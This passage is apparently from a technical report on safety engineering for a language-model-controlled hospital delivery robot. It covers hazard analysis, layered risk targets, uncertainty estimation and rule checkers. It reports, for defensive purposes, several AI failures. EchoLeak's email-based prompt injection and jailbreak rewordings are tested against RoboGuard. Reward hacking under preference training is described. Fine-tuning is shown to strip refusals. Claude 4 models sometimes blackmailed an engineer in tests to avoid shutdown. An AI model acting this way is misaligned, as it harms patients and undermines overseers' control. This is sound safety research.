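Several of these causes involve a wrong picture of the situation, and none requires a broken part. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander that crashed because its computer registered the vibration of its unfolding legs as a touchdown and switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. Thomas calls a controller's picture of the situation its process model. For a language model, part of that picture is the text in its input, such as the transcript and the ward list, which engineers can read and correct. The rest comes from training and engineers can't inspect it, so constraints like the ones in the table should hold whatever the model has learned.

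Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, found that many of the hazards in a hospital prototype also came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states, not from component failures. Their robot, MammoBot, has two arms that hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, because the radiation prevents staff from doing so. They combined STPA with SHARD, an adaptation of the older hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for software. SHARD analysts ask what would happen if each flow of information were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong.

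Generative planning makes part of the hazard analysis harder. *ARGOS* (2026) criticises existing automated hazard analysis for starting from a fixed list of robot functions, since open-ended instructions create new behaviour during operation. The criticism applies only partly to the invented robot, which can combine just five actions. An analyst can go through all five with the checklist, but can't cover every situation in which they might occur. Limiting the list of actions is therefore a safety decision.

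Some of the remaining situations can only be analysed when they arise. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a language model examines every spoken command before the robot plans anything. It checks the task, the surroundings and the user, each for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. A language model can miss the same dangers as the planner, so this check can add to the design-time analysis but can't replace it.

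Language models can also help during design. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they worked through the STPA checklist effectively. Alexander would urge caution here too, because hazard analysis is useful mainly for what the team learns about its system, and a finished hazard list doesn't show whether the team learned it. A reasonable compromise is for the engineers to fill in the table themselves and then ask a model what is missing.

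### Gathering what people need

Patients and nurses know things about a ward that engineers don't, so they should help write the list of losses. Stefanakos and colleagues worked out each step of the X-ray procedure with clinicians and patient representatives before looking for hazards. In their design, thermal sensors track the patient's posture so that the system needs no ordinary camera images of a partly undressed person. Either the patient or the radiographer can stop the robot by voice. In the planned procedure, the radiographer confirms the patient's consent before each large change of position, and at the end the robot's arms go soft until staff take over.

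Bornoff and colleagues recommend workshops for this purpose. Participants state their ethical, legal and organisational concerns using a worksheet called the Trustworthiness Canvas and sets of risk and guardrail cards.

In the invented hospital, a patient recovering from a stroke says that her speech is slurred in the mornings, so the team requires the robot to accept a yes or no by touch as well as by voice. Nurses want quick deliveries, but patients who are hard of hearing need time to answer. The team might settle on having the robot wait 20 seconds for an answer and then call a nurse. It should record who asked for each requirement, which hazard it addresses and how to test it. Otherwise an engineer who wants faster deliveries may later cut the wait to five seconds without knowing that it protects patients who are hard of hearing.

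### Making robustness testable

Nurses may also ask for a robot that "understands everyone, even when it's noisy". Nobody can test that. Besides the performance to protect and the disturbances to survive, Tamponi and colleagues want the team to name the operating environment and the loss of performance it will tolerate. A testable version for the invented robot might read:

"On wards 3 to 6, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., with background noise of up to 70 decibels and adults speaking either of the hospital's two main languages, the robot plans a delivery to the wrong patient in at most 1 of 2,000 instructions and asks the speaker to repeat the request in at most 1 of 10."

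The wards, hours, speakers and noise limit define the operating domain, and noise up to that limit is also the disturbance. The two error rates define the performance the robot must maintain. The requirement must limit both, because a robot that always asked people to repeat themselves would never go to the wrong patient. Tamponi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one. They also insist on a baseline, so the team has to measure both rates in a quiet room before it can say how much the noise affects them.

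The team also has to specify what happens outside the domain. Above 70 decibels, for instance, the robot could show the request on a screen and wait for someone to confirm it by touch.

Operational and user robustness need their own requirements. If the hospital renumbers its rooms, the robot must not drive until its map matches the new plan. If a patient says that a nurse has approved early tablets, the tray must stay locked until a nurse confirms it. The relevant disturbances also depend on the model, according to Tamponi and colleagues. Misheard words affect a language model that reads a transcript, while echoes may cause more errors in one that processes sound directly, so an old list of disturbances can be incomplete after a change of model.

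### What formal rules leave out

Software can check some requirements automatically, but only after someone translates them from ordinary language into formal rules. "Keep a safe distance from people" might become "whenever the sensors detect a person within half a metre, the speed is zero". This rule is precise, but it doesn't cover people the sensors miss or a drip line that trails a metre from a patient's arm. It also prevents the robot from handing someone a tray, a required task that involves moving within half a metre of them.

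Tan distinguishes the gap between a requirement and the formal rule that expresses it from the gap between that rule and the program that checks it. Engineers can sometimes close the second gap with a mathematical proof. When the requirement is in ordinary language, a proof generally can't close the first gap, so a person with the right authority has to judge whether the rule is good enough, and the rule they approve may still not match the requirement.

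The wing spar study used a computer model of stress, which divides a part into small elements. The result is trustworthy only if it settles as the elements get smaller. Tan knew that the stress would not settle at the root, where the spar is clamped, and approved a rule that left that area out. The peak then appeared at the other end, where the load enters the spar. It rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals between the medium and the fine model, a change of 25.9% against a limit of 5%. Without a rule fixed in advance, the result could easily have been called a pass, because the higher value was still only about half of what the metal can bear. Instead, the program gave no verdict and the question went to an engineer. Tan left the rule unchanged and recorded the missing region as a limitation.

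A related mistake can happen when a team splits a requirement between a program and a human reviewer. If the reviewer checks only what the team has listed as unsuitable for the program, nobody checks anything the team assigned to neither.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns general safety rules into formal constraints for the robot's current surroundings while the robot is working. This helps with situations nobody foresaw, but no person approves each constraint before the robot relies on it.

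Tan includes this loss in a formula for whether AI with a check does better than the process it replaces:

gain ≥ P(E) × (q − η − γ)

The gain is the increase in the probability that the result meets the real requirement. P(E) is the share of cases in which the check accepts the AI's output, and q is the error rate of the old process on those same cases. As before, η is the share of accepted outputs that break the formal rule, and γ is the share that satisfy the rule but fail the real requirement. Suppose the check accepts 80% of cases, the old process gets 3% of them wrong, η is 0.5% and γ is 1%. The gain is then at least 0.8 × (3% − 0.5% − 1%), or 1.2 percentage points. If γ is 3%, the formula no longer guarantees any gain, however good the checking program is. The formula applies only to work that recurs, and it assumes that people handle the rejected cases as well as they did before.

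### A safety target in numbers

Suppose the hospital will accept no more than one hazardous action in ten years from a robot that receives 1,000 instructions a day. The robot will receive 1,000 × 365 × 10 = 3.65 million instructions in that time, so the target is one hazardous action per 3.65 million instructions, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per instruction. Measured per hour, this is still about a thousand times less strict than the target of the driver assistance architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed.

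No language model comes close to such a figure on its own, so the team divides it between three layers. The model may write a hazardous plan for 1 in 1,000 instructions. A rule checker, which compares each plan with explicit rules, may miss 1 in 100 of those. The motion safety layer, conventional software that slows or stops the robot near people and obstacles, may miss 1 in 100 of what remains. If the layers fail independently of one another, the result is:

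1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

On the ward, this means one hazardous plan a day. One gets past the checker every 100 days, and one also gets past the motion layer every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Dividing the requirement among the layers also makes testing feasible, because checking a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of trials rather than tens of millions.

The result is 2.7 times better than the target, which is a small margin. If the rule checker missed 1 in 50 hazardous plans instead of 1 in 100, the robot would still meet the target. If the motion layer were also twice as bad as planned, the rate would be 1 in 2.5 million and the robot would miss the target. The margin also matters because the target is an average. A robot that met it exactly would have a 26% chance of two or more hazardous actions in ten years. At 1 in 10 million, the chance is about 5%.

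The model's share is an assumption the team has to test. The best planner in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wrote a dangerous plan on 28.3% of tasks with a hidden danger. A model that did equally badly on the ward would stay within 1 in 1,000 only if fewer than 1 in 283 instructions, or about three or four a day, involved such a danger.

The team also has to repeat the division for each hazard, because a layer helps only with hazards it can detect. The motion layer can prevent a collision, but it can't detect that a tray belongs to someone else. Suppose half of the model's hazardous plans would send a tray to the wrong patient, which is one every two days. The rule checker would miss one of these every 200 days, and no later layer would stop the handover. The team therefore has to use a scanner as the last layer for this hazard. If the scanner misses 1 in 100, a tray would reach the wrong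 patient once every 20,000 days.

The target applies to one robot. If a manufacturer has 100 such robots in service and each just meets the target, it should expect ten hazardous actions a year, so it may need a stricter target than any single hospital would choose.

The simplest improvement may be to send the model fewer instructions. If nurses use the four buttons for the 920 standard requests, the model handles 80 a day and writes a hazardous plan about every 12 days instead of daily, provided those 80 are no more dangerous than the average request. They may well be more dangerous, since they are the unusual ones. The calculation also needs an error rate for the buttons, because a nurse in a hurry can press the wrong one.

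## Adapting the model and estimating its uncertainty

In the hospital example, the safety target allows the language model one hazardous plan in 1,000 instructions. A general model has no information about the ward's patients, routes or rules, so the team has to adapt it. The adapted model will still get some requests wrong, and the team needs a way to detect these errors before the robot moves. Of the four common adaptation methods, prompt instructions and retrieval change the text the model receives, while fine-tuning and preference training change its parameters.

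### Instructions and approved documents

Instructions are text that engineers place ahead of every request. For the invented robot, they might describe its role, list its five actions and tell it to ask for a first name when two patients share a surname. Instructions change the probabilities of what the model writes next, so they make some plans more or less likely but rule none out. They mainly improve user robustness, because engineers can use them to prepare the model for ambiguous requests.

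Their effect on safety can be small. Nakao and Takemoto took the 17 robot planners that violated medical ethics most often and reminded them, before and after each harmful instruction, to be a responsible AI. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model, MedGemma 4B, also went from refusing 7.0% of harmless requests to refusing 96.3%, while its violation rate on the harmful ones stayed above 70%.

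Popular prompting techniques can also lower accuracy. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma 4B on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The model answered 47.6% correctly when asked directly, 41.9% when told to reason step by step, and 35.7% when first shown three worked examples. MedGemma 4B is small by current standards, so newer models may behave differently, but a team can run the same comparison on its own model.

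Retrieval software compares the request with an index of approved documents and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. The invented robot could receive today's ward list and the fasting rules this way. Retrieval mostly improves operational robustness. When two patients swap beds, staff update the list and the next plan uses it, with no retraining.

Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage, when a document is out of date, or when only part of it reaches the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested MedGemma 4B on 1,000 research questions, each answered by an abstract. The model got 45.8% right with the whole abstract, 34.5% with no abstract, and either 44.5% or 13.8% with half of it, depending on which half it was given. The paper is inconsistent about which half lowered accuracy. According to its discussion, the drop came from losing the opening, but according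 to its method section, the better version kept the final half. Because one half of the abstract gave much worse results than no abstract, the invented robot should refuse to plan from an incomplete ward list.

Retrieved text can also contain commands. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without any action by the user. If the robot's index included notes that visitors can edit, the robot could treat a sentence in a note as an instruction. Limiting the index to documents that a named person has approved removes the easiest route for such an attack.

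### Fine-tuning and preference training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task. Each example pairs an input x with a target output y, and training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −average of log P(y | x; θ)

which means making the target outputs more probable. For the invented robot, x could be a noisy transcript and y the correct plan. Many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Fine-tuning mainly helps technical robustness, because the model learns the accents, noises and phrasings in the examples.

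Fine-tuning can also make the model worse outside its training examples. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared versions of MedGemma 4B that answer questions about chest X-rays, including one with LoRA in all 34 layers and another with LoRA in only five. On images from a Boston hospital, the 34-layer version scored 84.3% and the five-layer version 89.9%. On images from a Spanish hospital, the five-layer version scored 82.1% and the 34-layer version 40.0%, well below the 59.0% that the model scored without this fine-tuning.

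Preference training starts from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Engineers commonly train a preference model that gives each output a score r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and then adjust the language model towards outputs with higher scores. This suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as a kind way to refuse a request, and it mainly serves user robustness. It fails when the score and the real aim diverge. If the raters prefer short exchanges, the robot may learn to skip the question that would have caught a wrong bed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls this reward hacking. The survey adds that learning only from recorded data avoids dangerous trial and error, but can leave behaviour unpredictable where the real setting differs from the recordings.

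### Rewording, noise and order

Small changes in wording can still make an adapted model fail. LIBERO-Para tests a simulated robot arm on 4,092 rewordings of ten instructions while the scene and the task stay the same. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) reports that SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, succeeds in 83% of attempts with the original wording and 8% with the new wording. Other models, with up to 7.5 billion parameters, lose 22 to 52 percentage points.

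Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for the cause inside another model, VLA-Adapter. When they ran it on reworded instructions but replaced one internal signal with the signal that the original wording produces, success rose from 60% to 96%. The network had therefore kept enough information to identify the task, but the part that generates movements responded badly to a slightly unfamiliar signal. To address this, they took the meaning of the instruction from a separate, frozen text encoder and retrained the movement part from scratch. Arora and colleagues go further and convert each instruction into a short code from a fixed vocabulary. The part that moves the arm never receives the words, so two phrasings with the same code lead to the same behaviour.

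| Remedy | Robot model | Success on reworded instructions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 27,222 paraphrases (Arora and colleagues) | SmolVLA | 8% | 36.5% |
| Fixed codes between language and movement (Arora and colleagues) | CoBoVLA, a new model | – | 78.5% |
| Separate text encoder (Yin and Zhang) | SmolVLA | 4.5% | 49.1% |
| Separate text encoder (Yin and Zhang) | VLA-Adapter | 46.8% | 70.9% |
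| Separate text encoder (Yin and Zhang) | π0.5 | 73.6% | 75.6% |

The two teams blame the architecture more than the training data, and the weak result of fine-tuning on paraphrases supports this view. However, Arora and colleagues cite a team that removed nearly all of the performance loss by fine-tuning a different model, OpenVLA, on paraphrases of another set of tasks. The strongest of the three existing models in the table, π0.5, owes much of its stability to broad training data and gained only two points from the redesign. Changing the architecture and changing the training data both help, but even CoBoVLA fails on about a fifth of reworded instructions (21.5% of the attempts compared in the table and 18.9% of the full set).

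Medical models have the same weakness. In the chest X-ray study, nine models switched between yes and no 3% to 37% of the time when the question was reworded. Using a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6% to 8% of answers, while reframing the question, such as "Can X be identified?" for "Is there X?", changed 25% to 35%. Sadanandan and Behzadan then found an internal feature of MedGemma 4B that responds to framing. Holding it fixed reduced the number of changed answers by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

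The order of the input matters too. In the exam study, MedGemma 4B changed its answer to 59.1% of the questions when Sadanandan and Behzadan rearranged the options. A majority vote over four orders raised its accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0%. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 coped well with misspelled words but lost 2% to 3% of its accuracy when the answer options were reordered. For the invented robot, the obvious input to reorder is the list of patients on the ward.

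Changes in what a robot sees can be as damaging as changes in wording. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot models under disturbances in simulation. Image noise lowered their success rates by 10 to 70 percentage points, and moving the camera or the arm's starting position reduced some models' success rates from about 95% to below 30%. When the camera was moved, a model that also had a camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for a version without one. *RobustVLA* (2025) instead trains the model on the disturbances that harm it most.

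Stable output can also be a bad sign, because the model may be ignoring its input. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, one model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they named a different object, success dropped almost to zero because the robot usually went for the original one. *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports that rewording barely affected a robot model called ACT, probably because ACT ignores language. MedGemma 27B changed its answers less often than the 4B version, but 85% of its answers also stayed the same when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image. A rewording test therefore needs a companion test in which the output should change. The invented robot should plan the same trip for "bed 12" and "bed twelve", but a different one for "bed 14".

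### Harmless training can weaken safeguards

Developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that it happens even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning two older models on mathematics, sentiment classification and code.

Fine-tuning on a few harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models that had answered almost no harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a team that checked only task performance could miss the damage.

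An earlier explanation for why fine-tuning damages safety was that a few unusual examples pull the parameters against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing high-conflict, low-conflict or random examples, and all three sets did comparable damage. Screening out the most conflicting examples is therefore not enough. The signal for refusing survived inside the fine-tuned model, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it in the last layers. This explains why the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a refusal-like phrase could cut unsafe answers by 50%. LoRA offered some protection, but less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

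The data used to fine-tune a medical model may itself be harmful. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 100,000 answers to patients' questions from a widely used training set, and it rated only 27.7% as relatively safe. Their method gives more weight to examples that help a model reproduce a set of clinician-reviewed answers. Compared with the best alternative method, it raised the share of safe answers by 4.6 percentage points on one model and 3.0 on another.

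The effect of medical fine-tuning on safety varies between models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, found that one medical model scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for the general model it came from. But when Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, seven had lower violation rates and seven did not. A team can't predict whether fine-tuning will make its model more safe or less safe, so it has to repeat its safety tests after every round.

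Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its robot on 2,000 transcripts of ordinary deliveries. Each one ends with a tray delivered to a bed, so the training always rewards completing the request. When a patient then says that a nurse has approved early tablets, the robot may fetch them. The team should add transcripts in which the right plan is to call a nurse, and keep the lock on the tray whatever the tests show.

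Preserving a model's refusals during fine-tuning usually reduces task performance. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that protects the internal patterns behind refusals. Across three kinds of task, including medical questions, ordinary LoRA performed slightly better than this method but lost far more of the refusals.

### Training in human needs and values

RobustifAI aims to embed people's needs in the neural model itself. Some of the most detailed public evidence on whether training can do this comes from Anthropic, which studies its own Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. The researchers attribute this mostly to a gap in training, because nearly all of the safety training at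 that time consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas involved using tools. A hospital should expect a similar gap if it takes a model that is considerate in conversation and lets it move trays.

Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted a very similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

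Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of a quite different kind of data, in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, matched the gain from about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. It also led to better results on a broader audit of behaviour, whereas training on test-like cases had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. Data quality mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

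These experiments used older models and fictional scenarios, and none involved a physical machine. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Their results show that better methods exist, but they do not justify a developer in assuming that those methods have worked.

Training can therefore make considerate behaviour more frequent, but it can't guarantee it. The invented robot's training material should explain that it waits 20 seconds for an answer because some patients are hard of hearing. With that reason, it might also wait for patients who are confused or half asleep. To check this, the team should leave such patients out of the training data and test the robot with them. The 20-second wait itself belongs in the control software, where later fine-tuning can't change it.

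### Confidence and agreement

Abstention means that the system declines to act and passes the case to a person or a fallback. Zheng and colleagues want every learned component to report "unknown" when its uncertainty exceeds a limit, rather than present a guess as fact. This requires a measure of uncertainty.

The simplest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask how confident it is, but even well-calibrated answers can be useless. A model that gives 90% confidence to every plan and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the bad plans. Rabanser and colleagues found this weakness in AI agents.

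Engineers with access to the model's internals can read the probabilities directly. In the exam study, Sadanandan and Behzadan ignored MedGemma 4B's written answers and took the answer letter it gave the highest probability. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8% and the model's preference for certain answer positions almost disappeared, because the probabilities contained information that was missing from the written answers.

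Another measure of uncertainty is agreement among several answers to the same request, or to reordered versions of it. The system abstains if the answers differ. On the exam questions, this would have meant abstaining often, because the answers to 59% of them changed after one rearrangement.

Agreement also can't reveal an error that every sample shares. Suppose speech recognition turns "bed fifteen" into "bed fifty" on a ward that has both. Ten samples from the language model would all send the robot to bed 50, because they all start from the same transcript. To catch this, the speech recogniser has to supply several possible transcripts, and the planner has to plan from each.

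### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any of these measures into a statistical guarantee. It uses a set of calibration cases with known right answers, which the team must not have used for training. For the invented robot, the score of a case could be 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right bed, so a high score means that the system did badly. The rule is:

1. Compute the scores of n calibration cases and sort them from lowest to highest.
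2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and take as the threshold the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new request, compute the score that each bed would have if it were the right one, and keep every bed whose score is at or below the threshold.

The resulting set contains the right bed with probability at least 1 − α. With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th score, since 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If that score is 0.96, the set includes every bed with a probability of at least 4%. If the system gives 98% to bed 15, the set contains only that bed and the robot can go. If it gives 90% to bed 15 and 8% to bed 50, the set contains both and the robot asks.

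If the new request comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of falling within the first 990. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets are larger and the system asks more often.

If the robot acts alone only when the set contains one bed, it goes to the wrong bed on at most 1% of all requests. The error rate among the requests it handles alone can be higher, up to 1.25% if it handles 80% of all requests alone. The right answer must also be among the options, so the list needs an entry for "none of these beds".

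The hospital sets a stricter error rate for the model, 1 in 1,000. With α = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 calibration cases, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest calibration score. A single badly recorded request could then determine how cautious the robot is, so the team would want several thousand cases.

The guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 requests come from people who speak clearly, and the set misses the right bed for 0.5% of these. The other 50 come from patients who slur their words after a stroke, and it misses the right bed for 10.5% of these. That makes 4.75 + 5.25 = 10 misses in 1,000, which meets the promised 1%, but the stroke patients face 21 times the risk. Calibrating separately for each group solves this if the team can identify the group and collect enough cases for it. The true miss rate also depends on which cases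 end up in the calibration sample. With 999 cases and α = 0.01, it would usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for a given robot.

The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. If everybody on the ward wears a mask during an outbreak, muffled speech might push 5% of new scores above the old threshold. The robot would then miss the right bed for 5% of requests, and nothing in the calculation would show it. The same can happen after a change of model, microphone or ward. Zheng and colleagues point to bounds that vary with the state of the system, which can help with conditions the team has measured. The team needs monitoring during operation to detect other conditions.

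### What handing over can achieve

CoBoVLA's results allow an estimate of what abstention could gain in robotics, because the codes between language and movement show whether the system understood the instruction. The arm succeeded on 81.1% of the 4,092 reworded instructions. It succeeded on 91.0% of those for which the language stage produced the expected code, and on 27.2% of the rest. These figures imply that the system misread about 15.5% of the instructions.

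A perfect detector of misreadings would hand over that 15.5% and cut the failure rate from 18.9% to 9.0% on the rest. This is an upper limit on the improvement, because Arora and colleagues identified the misreadings by comparing the codes with the correct ones, which a robot in use doesn't have. The remaining 9.0% are failures of planning or movement, which a confidence measure for language would not detect. At the same rate, a ward with 1,000 requests a day would have 155 calls to a nurse, about one every nine minutes, before any false alarms.

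## Checking the model's output against explicit rules

Better training makes dangerous plans rarer, and abstention stops some of the rest, but neither gives engineers a limit they can read, dispute and test. A neuro-symbolic system can provide one because it combines a neural network with explicit rules. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) explains that neural networks cope with noisy, partial input but their reasoning is rarely visible, while rules support exact reasoning but become brittle when information is missing. Engineers can combine the two in many ways, for example by penalising broken rules during training. This section covers a simpler arrangement, in which the model proposes an action and a conventional program checks it before the machine moves.

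### One instruction, step by step

Suppose a nurse tells the invented delivery robot, "Take Mrs Lind her lunch." The language model has to answer in a fixed format that allows only the robot's five actions:

pick up(tray 7), drive(corridor B), drive(bed 15), hand over(tray 7)

A program first checks the form of the model's plan. A step such as drive(bed 50) fails this check if the ward has no bed 50. The next program can read a plan that passes, but the plan may still be unsafe.

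That program reads the symbolic record of the ward, in which corridor B is blocked and tray 7 belongs to bed 15. In RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues built to guard robots that use language-model planners, the record is a graph. Its nodes are places and objects, and its edges show where the robot can drive and what it can reach from each place.

The rules refer to the same names. Engineers often write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over a sequence of events. G means "always", F "eventually", ¬ "not", ∨ "or" and → "implies".

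| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G ¬drive(corridor B) | The robot never drives into corridor B |
| G (hand over(tray 7) → at(bed 15)) | Whenever the robot hands over tray 7, it is at bed 15 |
| F (hand over(tray 7) ∨ call nurse) | At some point the robot hands over the tray or calls a nurse |

Linear temporal logic can express order, such as unlocking a door before entering. That example comes from *U-Define* (2026), which describes a planning tool that checks plans against users' own rules. The logic originally described processes that never end. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that plan checkers use a version for finite sequences, in which "eventually" means "before the plan ends".

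The checker converts the rules into a state machine and feeds it the plan one step at a time. Picking up the tray breaks no rules. Driving into corridor B breaks the first rule, so the checker stops at step two and reports which rule the plan broke. It can then send this report to the language model and ask for another plan, a loop that Zheng and colleagues call propose-verify-refine. If the new plan goes through corridor C, it passes and the robot sets off. If the model's plans keep failing, the robot rejects the request and calls a nurse. RoboGuard replaces the failed plan with one derived from the safety rules instead of asking the model again.

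Checking a plan against the rules shows only whether that plan follows them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that standard temporal logic gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas the safety of a model with random outputs is probabilistic. The robot therefore has to check every plan, and the team still has to test how often the model writes plans that break the rules.

A rule can also be well formed and wrong. Suppose the team wants the robot to keep the tray until the patient answers, and writes ¬hand over(tray 7) U answer, where U means "until". In the standard notation, U also requires that the patient eventually answers. If Mrs Lind is asleep and never answers, the robot breaks the rule even if it correctly keeps the tray and calls a nurse. The team needs the "weak until" operator, which doesn't require an answer. Both versions pass a syntax check, so finding the mistake would take a human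 reviewer or a test case.

### What the contract must contain

The checker works from entries that neural networks write about the ward, not from direct observation, so the team needs a contract that defines what each entry means. Zheng and colleagues list what such a contract should specify. The table applies their list to the entry "corridor B is blocked".

| Contract item | What the hospital might specify | What could go wrong without it |
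|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Blocked" means a gap narrower than 70 cm | The camera software reports a slipper on the floor as a blocked corridor |
| Units and coordinates | Metres, measured from the ward's main door | The checker reads 80 centimetres as 80 metres |
| Validity in time | The entry expires after two minutes | The robot avoids a corridor that has been clear for hours |
| Uncertainty | A probability, with the conditions under which it holds | A guess from a dark corridor counts as a fact |
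| Provenance | Which camera and which model version | Nobody can trace a wrong entry to its source |
| Unknown | Reported when the camera has no view, and treated as blocked | A missing entry counts as a clear corridor |

The "unknown" entry matters because many checkers allow whatever no rule forbids. In one RoboGuard trial, the robot started with an empty map and the guard produced no constraints. The guard added a rule against driving into a person only after the robot had found a person. That worked because the robot was exploring cautiously, but a robot entering a crowded ward with an empty map would also start with no rules.

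A contract also lists the conditions a component relies on, such as lighting, sensor quality and response time. Zheng and colleagues stress that writing these down guarantees nothing by itself. But if the team can show that a new camera model meets the old contract, it may not need to verify the whole robot again.

Actions need contracts too, because a command can succeed without the system detecting it. Suppose a robot hands over a cup of tablets, but the sensor that should confirm this fails. A planner that treats missing confirmation as failure would fetch a second dose. To prevent this, *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives each device action a contract that specifies when the robot may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence proves the effect, and how to recover. An unknown outcome stays unresolved even if the planner makes a new plan. The robot may look again or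 stop, but it may repeat the action only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed and the contract permits a repeat. In simulated tests, the system completed all 14 scenarios it was supposed to complete and sent no forbidden commands.

### How many hazards the checks catch

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, each phrased in ten ways and tried in three simulated settings. RoboGuard's general rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The language model that turned these rules into formulas never received the user's words. Without RoboGuard, the planner carried out 1.3% of plainly worded harmful requests and 92.3% of those that an automated attack had reworded to get past its refusals. With RoboGuard, it carried out 2.3% of the reworded requests, or 5.2% when the attacker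 could see RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard also stopped all 35 attacks of the same kind on a real wheeled robot.

The checking step is provably correct relative to the formulas it receives, so the failures came from the language model's translation. In some trials, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing its formulas, the share of attacks that succeeded in one setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

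Other teams have since obtained weaker results for RoboGuard. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reran the 70 requests with a different language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and RoboGuard let 10% of the attacks through. That paper proposes a competing method, RuleGraph, which let none through. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guards, none of them their own, in a simulated home with 300 unsafe instructions and five kinds of attack. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the unsafe episodes. Harm occurred in 24% of all unsafe episodes, compared with 48% without a guard. That drop of 24 percentage points is larger than the share of episodes in which RoboGuard intervened, so something else about the guarded set-up must have contributed. The results may be weaker than the original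 ones partly because the original tests used a robot that drives around and inspects things, while the simulated home involved handling objects and appliances.

RoboGuard writes its formulas while the robot works, whereas *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates rules beforehand. Its language model turns a written laboratory rule into a record with six fields: the type of constraint, the substances, the condition, the actions it applies to, the severity and the response. For the rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach), the record covers pouring, transferring and mixing, and the response is to block the action. A conventional program compiles each record into a monitor that allows, changes or stops the robot's next movement. No language model takes part while the robot is moving, and a chemist can read the record before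 anyone uses it.

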